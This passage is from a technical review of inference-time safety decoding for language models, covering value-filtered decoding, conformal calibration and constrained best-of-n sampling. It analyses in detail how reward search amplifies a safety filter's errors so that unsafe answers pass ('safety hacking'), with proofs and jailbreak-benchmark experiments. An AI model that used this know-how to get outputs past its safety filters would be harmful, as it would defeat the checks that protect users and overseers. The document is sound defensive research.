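| Decoder | Alpaca within budget | Alpaca reward | Beaver within budget | Beaver reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5% | 6.15 | 75.9% | 5.83 |
| Best-of-200 with budget | 60.1% | 7.51 | 97.8% | 9.01 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 99.7% | 10.26 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 100% | 10.27 |

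The search raised both safety and reward, but it took 71 seconds per answer on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver, compared with about one second for each base model. Even with the critic, 9% of Alpaca's answers exceeded the budget. Beaver had a perfect score, but the dataset has 3,400 test prompts, so by the 3/m rule that score is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.09%.

The researchers measured safety with the same cost model that guided the search. The percentages therefore measure how often answers stayed within that model's budget, and a harmful answer could count as safe if the model underestimated its cost. A useless answer can also have a low cost. When ARGS followed the cost model on Beaver, 98.4% of its answers stayed within the budget, but their average reward was 0.01, and the published examples are barely coherent. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

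### Removing tokens that are likely to lead to harm

Einbinder and colleagues use a safety model to restrict which tokens the decoder may choose. Their value function, V, is the probability that the base model would finish safely from a given point. Value-filtered decoding removes every next token that would bring V below a threshold c, then samples from the remaining tokens in proportion to their base probabilities. Of all next-token distributions that exclude the removed tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

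Suppose the base model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time and then always finishes safely. The other 10% of the time, it opens with "Sure" and finishes safely in 40% of those cases, so its base risk is 6%. At c = 0.5, the filter removes "Sure" and the risk falls to zero, but the filter also blocks the safe answers that begin with "Sure", which are 4% of all base-model responses.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the filtered decoder is at least as safe as the base model on every prompt. They also prove that, from any point the filtered decoder can reach, the probability of a safe ending is at least c. The proof works backwards from the end of the response. If the average value of the possible next tokens is at least c, removing those below c can only raise the average.

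If the values are exact, a floor of 0.5, or any floor c above zero, guarantees that every completed response is safe, as long as at least one opening token passes the filter. A finished response has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, so the filter removes every token that would complete an unsafe response. The decoder also always has a permitted token, because the value of an unfinished response is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by their base probabilities. If that average is at least c, at least one extension must also have a value of at least c.

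This argument doesn't depend on how the decoder chooses among the surviving tokens. The decoder could always pick the one that a hostile reward scored highest, and the guided risk q would still be zero. It wouldn't need to limit the risk multiplier K or start from a small base risk p.

With exact values, the threshold affects when the filter acts, but not whether the final response is safe. At c = 0.3, the decoder in the example could begin with "Sure", but the filter would later remove any token that left too small a chance of a safe ending.

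### How often the filter interferes with safe answers

A filter can also block a response that would have ended safely. For a prompt with base risk p, Einbinder and colleagues prove that the share of safe base-model responses the filter would interrupt is at most

c/(1 − c) · p/(1 − p).

The proof follows a response that will end safely and compares the current odds of an unsafe ending with the odds at the start:

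S = ((1 − V)/V) / (p/(1 − p)).

By Bayes' rule, S is the probability of the tokens so far among unsafe responses, divided by their probability among safe ones. S starts at 1, and its next value, averaged over safe responses, equals its current value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, the chance that S ever reaches a level L on a safe response is therefore at most 1/L. V falls below c when S exceeds ((1 − c)/c) · ((1 − p)/p), and substituting this for L gives the bound.

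The same formula holds across many prompts if p is the average base risk, because the bound counts only safe responses and risky prompts produce fewer of them. If 99% of base-model responses are safe, a threshold of 0.5 interrupts at most about 1% of the safe ones, and a threshold of 0.9 interrupts at most 9%. At the running example's base risk of 1 in 10,000, even a threshold of 0.99 interrupts at most 1%. In the "Sorry" and "Sure" example, the bound is 6.4%, and 4.3% of safe responses are actually interrupted.

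With exact values and a safe base model, the filter would therefore prevent all harm while rarely changing a safe answer. The bound applies to responses the base model writes without reward guidance. If a reward often favours tokens the filter removes, the filter will intervene more often.

### Conformal calibration

Nobody can compute V exactly for a real language model, so Einbinder and colleagues train a small network to predict it from the model's internal state. They use another language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to label finished responses as safe or unsafe. When the decoder uses predictions instead of the exact V, S may no longer behave like a fair game, and the bound may fail.

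They restore control over needless interventions with conformal calibration, which sets a threshold from held-out examples and makes no assumption about how accurate the predictor is. It has three steps:

1. Collect base-model responses that the judge labelled safe, on prompts not used for training.
2. Record the lowest predicted value at any point in each response. The filter would interrupt the response if this minimum fell below the threshold.
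3. Choose the highest threshold that would interrupt few enough of these responses to meet a target rate, α.

If n calibration responses are safe, the threshold may interrupt at most ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1 of them, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, about 860 of the 1,000 calibration responses were safe, so with α = 5% the threshold could interrupt at most 42 of them.

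The guarantee assumes that a new safe response comes from the same source as the calibration responses. Its minimum is then equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking, so the probability of a needless intervention is at most α, averaged over possible calibration sets and new responses. In the experiments, the measured rate closely followed the target.

This guarantee does not cover how much harm the filter prevents. A predictor that gave every unfinished response a value of 0.9 would pass calibration with a threshold of 0.9, but the filter would never stop a response, safe or unsafe.

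A developer could instead calibrate on unsafe responses, choosing a threshold that fails to interrupt at most 1% of them. This requires at least 99 unsafe examples. If 1 in 10,000 of the base model's responses is unsafe, finding that many by ordinary sampling would take about a million responses. The guarantee would cover unsafe responses the base model writes on its own. But when the filter removes a token, the decoder continues with different text, which may also be unsafe. A reward changes the distribution of responses further.

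### Results with a learned value function

Einbinder and colleagues varied the target rate α and measured the share of final answers that the judge considered safe.

| Permitted needless interventions | Safe answers, HH-RLHF | Safe answers, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no filter | 84% | 86% |
| 5% | 83.0% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90.0% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 92.5% |
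| 85% | 96.0% | 95.0% |

When the filter could interrupt at most 5% of safe answers, it produced no clear improvement in safety on either dataset. On HH-RLHF, it reached 96% safety only when it could interrupt up to 65% of safe answers. With exact values and the same base risk of 16%, a threshold of 0.5 would have made every answer safe while interrupting at most 19% of the answers that were already safe.

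The learned predictor accounts for much of this gap. When the researchers averaged its scores over each quarter of a response and used a cut-off of 0.5, it recognised only 53% to 78% of unsafe responses, depending on the dataset and the quarter. Its predicted probabilities were off by about 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

The fallback rule can also let unsafe text through. At each step, the decoder draws up to 40 candidate tokens and takes the first whose predicted value meets the threshold. If none does, it uses the one with the highest predicted value. The fallback rate was under 10% in most settings but about 68% on HH-RLHF at the 85% target. Abstaining when no candidate passes would be safer but less useful.

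Some interventions made a safe answer unsafe. When asked about making Molotov cocktails, the base model declined and suggested safer subjects. The filter changed a token after the refusal had begun, and the new continuation described what the device contains. The same judge labelled the training data and the test answers, so its errors add further uncertainty. The researchers agreed with the judge on 91% of a balanced sample of 280 answers.

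The filter still produced safe answers more often than Controlled Decoding, which used the same learned predictor to reweight tokens. At roughly matched settings, 93.5% of the filter's answers on HH-RLHF were safe, compared with 90.5% for Controlled Decoding. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's rate was also 93.5%, compared with 79.5% for Controlled Decoding and 76% for the base model. The filter also left many answers identical to the base model's, while the other steering methods changed every answer.

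Einbinder and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to the fact that an error affects the filter only if it moves a token's predicted value across c, whereas any error can change the token probabilities under exponential reweighting. With weights of exp(10V) and errors of up to 0.1, the reweighted next-token distribution can be up to 0.46 from the correct one in total variation. The same errors would not affect the filter's distribution if no token's true value lay within 0.1 of c, but they could change it by more than 0.46 if many did. When the researchers added random noise to the predictions, the filter was safer than Controlled Decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, random noise is a mild test because a reward can systematically favour the predictor's mistakes.

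### How accurate the safety model has to be

The exact-value argument still holds with large prediction errors, as long as every prediction is within η of the true value and η is smaller than c. An unsafe finished response has a true value of zero, so its predicted value stays below c and the filter rejects it. At c = 0.5, predictions could be off by up to 49 percentage points without letting an unsafe response through.

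The decoder may still reach a prefix with no acceptable next token. A prefix that passes has a true value of at least c − η, which ensures only that some next token has a predicted value of at least c − 2η. If no token's predicted value reaches c, the decoder must abstain to keep the guarantee.

Testing covers only a sample of responses, so it can't establish a limit on every error. For HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues trained the predictor on 120,000 responses, 24 to each of 5,000 prompts. About one in seven of the base model's responses to such prompts is unsafe, so the predictor had many examples of harm to learn from. At a base risk of 1 in 10,000, 120,000 responses would include about 12 unsafe ones. Developers can add examples from deliberate attacks or from a less safe model, but the predictor must then recognise harm in text that the base model would rarely write.

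Conformal calibration requires new prompts to come from the same source as the calibration prompts, and a jailbreak is unlikely to meet that condition. Chittepu and colleagues try to allow for a mismatch by repeatedly resampling their calibration prompts, re-estimating λ each time and using the 97.5th percentile of the results. This gives a more cautious λ, but resampling can't add a type of prompt that was missing from the original set. They describe this method as a practical heuristic without a theoretical guarantee.

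## How reward search exploits the errors of a safety filter

A simpler method applies a safety model only to finished responses. The decoder draws n responses from the base model, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. If none remain, it abstains. Wachi and colleagues call this method constrained best-of-n. They call it "safety hacking" when the returned response passed the filter but is unsafe.

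Unsafe outputs have two causes, contamination and amplification. Contamination is the share of candidates that pass the filter but are unsafe, which depends on the filter. Amplification is the further increase from choosing among those candidates by reward, which selects unsafe ones more often than a random choice would.

A filter lowers the risk of a harmful response on each draw, but best-of-n selection can still multiply that risk by up to n. Suppose the base risk is 1 in 10,000 and the filter misses 1% of harmful responses. A single draw is then harmful and passes the filter 1 time in a million. With a reward that ranks harmful responses highest, best-of-64 returns a harmful response about 64 times in a million, compared with 6,400 without the filter. As with conformal calibration, it is hard to collect enough harmful responses to establish the 1% miss rate.

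### How much contamination a filter allows

The filter gives each response a score between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe) and accepts scores of at least b. An unsafe response that passes has a true value of 0 and a score of at least b, so its squared error is at least b². If ε is the filter's root-mean-square error on base-model responses and a is the fraction that pass, the contamination κ satisfies

κ ≤ ε² / (b² · a).

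In a toy problem that Wachi and colleagues constructed, 39% of draws are safe and pass, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Contamination is 1/40, or 2.5%. The formula gives a limit of 4.1%.

Raising the threshold b does little to strengthen this guarantee. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces 1/b² from 1.56 to 1.11, but it also lowers the pass rate a, which pushes the limit back up. The same change quadruples the paper's bound on the reward lost when the filter rejects good answers, because that bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − b). A stricter threshold may remove many unsafe responses in practice, but the filter's average error isn't enough to establish that it will.

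### Why the highest scores matter

Whether the reward amplifies contamination depends on which survivors get the highest scores. For any reward level t, let safe(t) be the probability that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t. Let unsafe(t) be the same probability for an unsafe draw. If none of the n draws is a safe survivor above t and at least one is an unsafe survivor above t, the decoder must return an unsafe response. Therefore

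P(unsafe response returned) ≥ (1 − safe(t))ⁿ − (1 − safe(t) − unsafe(t))ⁿ.

Swapping the two kinds of response gives the chance that the decoder must return a safe one, and subtracting that from 1 gives an upper limit:

P(unsafe response returned) ≤ 1 − (1 − unsafe(t))ⁿ + (1 − safe(t) − unsafe(t))ⁿ.

Both limits hold for every t, so an analyst can use the t that gives the tightest result. If 1% of draws are unsafe survivors that score above t, and no safe survivor can score that high, the decoder returns an unsafe response at least 63% of the time with 100 draws and at least 99% of the time with 500.

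In the toy problem, the learned reward equals the true reward plus random noise. Safe responses that pass the filter have an average learned reward of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Unsafe responses that pass average only 0.2, but their standard deviation is 1.0. Among the responses that pass and score above 0.8, there are about 71 safe ones for each unsafe one. Above 1.6, there are about 65 unsafe ones for each safe one. Increasing the number of candidates from a few to thousands therefore changes the decoder's usual choice from a safe response to an unsafe one.

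With one draw, the simulated decoder returned an unsafe response 2.3% of the time, close to the contamination rate of 2.5%. The calculated rate with 64 draws is about 10%. With 8,192 draws, the simulated rate was 99.96%, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.786 to 0.200. The lower limit with t = 1.75 puts the unsafe rate at 99.0% or more. Choosing a survivor at random kept the rate near 2.5% however many responses were drawn, so drawing more responses did not by itself raise the rate.

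The controls support the same explanation. When Wachi and colleagues gave unsafe survivors the same noise as safe ones, the failure rate fell to zero by 32 draws, because the safe responses' higher average then decided the outcome. When they gave unsafe survivors a standard deviation of 0.6, the failure rate was 69.7% at 8,192 draws.

They also prove, more generally, that the probability of returning an unsafe response approaches 1 as n grows if the analyst can keep raising t so that the expected number of safe survivors above t shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. Normally distributed reward errors meet this condition if their spread is wider for unsafe survivors and the true rewards are bounded. If the condition holds on 5% of prompts, the average failure rate across all prompts eventually reaches at least 5%, however safe the others are.

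### Accurate models that still fail

This can happen even when the filter and the reward model both have low average error. The paper's proof uses the earlier case of one safe response and one rare unsafe response, which has probability f. The filter gives the safe response a score of 1 and the unsafe one a score of exactly b, so both pass. Both have a true reward of 0, but the reward model gives the unsafe response a small positive score, ξ.

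Each model is wrong only on the unsafe response, so the root-mean-square errors are b√f for the filter and ξ√f for the reward model. The decoder returns the unsafe response whenever it draws it, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 1 in 10,000, b at 0.95 and ξ at 0.01, the errors are 0.0095 and 0.0001, so both models would look excellent in testing. But the decoder fails 63% of the time with 10,000 draws and 99% of the time with about 46,000. Making f a hundred times smaller cuts both errors by a factor of ten, but the failure rate still reaches 99% with about 4.6 million draws.

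This is consistent with the limit of n times the base risk, since failure becomes rarer as f shrinks if n stays fixed. But the result shows that making the models more accurate would not make it safe to search as widely as the budget allows.

### The experiment with language models

Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on harmful requests from three public benchmarks, JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. They used 179 prompts to set up the methods and 714 to test them. For each prompt, they drew 256 responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open chat model. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, Meta's open model for classifying unsafe text, and accepted those with a safety score of at least 0.95. They then used a classifier from the HarmBench project to determine which accepted responses were actually unsafe.

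The main reward model was Beaver, which the *Safe RLHF* project trained to score helpfulness. The researchers then repeated the selection with another open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, on the same responses, filter decisions and safety labels. They also tested Beaver with ShieldGemma, a smaller filter from Google, in place of Llama Guard.

The search returns an unsafe response either when no safe response passes the filter, or when some do but an unsafe response that also passes scores higher than all of them. The table divides the failures at 256 draws between these two cases. All figures are percentages of answered requests, and some totals differ slightly because of rounding.

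| Reward and filter | Unsafe, n = 1 | Unsafe, n = 256 | No safe survivor | Unsafe survivor scored highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver, Llama Guard | 9.1 | 13.4 | 1.6 | 11.7 |
| Skywork, Llama Guard | 9.1 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Beaver, ShieldGemma | 12.1 | 14.8 | 1.0 | 13.8 |

With a single draw, the reward has no alternatives to choose between, so every failure is a case with no safe survivor. Drawing more responses nearly eliminates such cases, which on its own would make the system much safer. The reward's tendency to score unsafe survivors above safe ones more than cancelled this benefit with Beaver, but cancelled only part of it with Skywork.

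The reward therefore explains the whole difference between 13.4% and 6.8%. In the plotted scores, a larger share of the unsafe survivors than of the safe ones fell at the top of Beaver's range. Under Skywork, the safe survivors extended further into the top of the range. The plots use at most 256 responses per prompt, so they don't show which response Skywork would rank first among 10,000.

Beaver's effect is real, but a hostile reward would do far more harm. When both safe and unsafe responses passed the ShieldGemma filter, Beaver scored an unsafe one highest 35% of the time. This happened on 13.8% of answered requests, so both kinds must have passed on about 39% of them. A hostile reward would have picked the unsafe response in all of those cases, for a failure rate of about 40% instead of 14.8%. Researchers have already shown that hostile guidance can make safety-trained models give harmful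 answers.

The rates in the table leave out requests on which the decoder abstained. With ShieldGemma, abstentions fell from 14.2% at one draw to 1.3% at 256, so unsafe answers as a share of all requests rose by more than the table shows, from roughly 10% to 15%. HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes, and the researchers do not treat its labels as the truth. If Beaver happens to give higher scores to harmless answers that the classifier wrongly marks as unsafe, part of the rise is an artefact. The researchers also had GPT-5 mini score the selected answers for safe helpfulness. With Beaver and Llama Guard, those scores fell with more draws, even though Beaver's own scores rose.

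### Why one reward favours unsafe answers

Beaver's preference comes from its training. *Safe RLHF* had people rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings. In the paper's example, "How to become a serial killer", the detailed answer is expected to rank higher for helpfulness and the refusal higher for harmlessness. The reward model predicted helpfulness fairly accurately, agreeing with 78% of human rankings. The project intended developers to use the two models together. Constrained best-of-n replaces the cost model with a filter, and Beaver's score doesn't penalize harm in the responses that pass.

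Separating helpfulness from safety has advantages. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference. *Safe RLHF* also trained language models on the helpfulness reward minus a fixed multiple of the cost. When the multiple was very small, which is close to using the helpfulness reward alone, training improved one goal at the expense of the other.

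*RewardBench* tested both Beaver models on pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness, harmlessness or both, and tested them on the same benchmark. The table shows how often each model preferred the right answer, which is a refusal in the first two columns and a helpful reply in the last.

| Reward model | Dangerous requests | Offensive requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
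|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver reward | 3.0% | 28.0% | 78.8% |
| Beaver cost model | 99.0% | 100% | 35.2% |
| Small models, helpfulness only | 0.2% | 18.7% | 91.4% |
| Small models, harmlessness only | 95.8% | 99.0% | 5.8% |
| Small models, both | 41.6% | 87.0% | 63.9% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 93.0% | 97.0% | 87.2% |

On dangerous requests, a pure helpfulness reward nearly always ranks the compliant answer above the refusal, which makes it close to the hostile reward in the worst-case calculations. Beaver did less damage in the filtering experiment than a hostile reward would, probably because many of the safe answers that passed the filter were helpful and not bare refusals. *BeaverTails* (2023), which trained a similar pair of models, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and whether people had labelled an answer safe. Even without a correlation across all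 answers, the reward could still favour unsafe ones among the highest scores, where best-of-n selects.

Training on both goals helped the small models only partly, and Tanwar and Atanasova examined their neurons to find out why. They identified the neurons most active on helpfulness data in the helpfulness models and those most active on harmlessness data in the harmlessness models. About half of the neurons were in both sets, compared with 30% expected by chance. In the models trained on both goals, switching off these shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one goal lowered accuracy by at most about 1 point.

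They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each single-goal model into the combined one. On safety tasks, copying from the helpfulness model and copying from the harmlessness model usually changed the combined model's accuracy in opposite directions, which suggests that the two goals compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the effect was close to zero, so the evidence for a conflict there is weak.

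The conflict may largely be a limitation of small models and their training data. ArmoRM did well in all three columns. Skywork also combines the goals, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports training it on 26 million preference pairs, selected from 40 million by human and automatic checks. The version in the filtering experiment scored 96.7% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, a harder successor to the benchmark in the table. On another benchmark, RMB, it was right in 82.8% of the harmlessness tests that involve choosing the best of several answers. This safety record is much better than Beaver's, although the benchmarks differ, and it is consistent with the lower failure rate. Skywork still makes errors, however, and a wider search can find them.

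Chittepu and colleagues' cost penalty has the same weakness as a filter, because a high reward can still rank a harmful answer first if the cost model scores it as harmless.

### Capping the amplification

Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which applies the chi-squared penalty of InferenceTimePessimism to the filter's survivors. The sampler clips the survivors' rewards to a fixed range of width S, then picks one survivor at random in proportion to that method's linear weights. With a penalty of strength β, no weight can exceed 1 + S/β. Since the weights average 1, their mean square is also at most 1 + S/β, so the chi-squared divergence from a random choice among survivors is at most S/β. The inequality given earlier for this divergence then limits the probability of an unsafe answer to

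κ + √((S/β) · κ(1 − κ)),

however many responses the decoder draws.

In the toy problem, κ is 2.5%, S is 4 and β is 1, so the limit is 0.025 + √(4 × 0.025 × 0.975), or about 34%. The measured rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n, so the limit was at least 14 times the measured rate. A developer who knew only the filter's average error would have to use 4.1% for κ, which gives a limit of about 45%.

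The cap on individual weights gives a tighter bound. If no survivor can become more than 1 + S/β = 5 times as likely as under a random choice, the risk is at most 5 × 2.5% = 12.5%. At these settings, this K-fold limit is the stricter of the two whenever contamination is below 20%, and its advantage grows as contamination falls.

Weaker penalties bring the amplification back. At 8,192 draws, the failure rate in the toy example was 1.5% with β = 1, 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15.2% with β = 0.02, which is still far below the 99.96% with plain selection.

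Constrained pessimistic sampling limits how far the reward can move the failure rate away from the contamination rate in either direction. This helps with Beaver, where the sampler's failure rate stayed closer to that of a random choice among survivors. The limit hurts when the reward ranks safe answers highest. With Skywork and 256 draws, the sampler returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain selection. Developers may do better without the limit if they have tested the reward's top-ranked answers and found them safe, but they lack that evidence when they accept rewards from other people.

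All these results assume that the decoder draws its candidates independently and filters them once. They don't cover tree search, repeated revision or agents that plan over several steps, where earlier scores influence what the model writes next. Wachi and colleagues expect that such methods could exploit a filter's errors more strongly, but haven't measured this.
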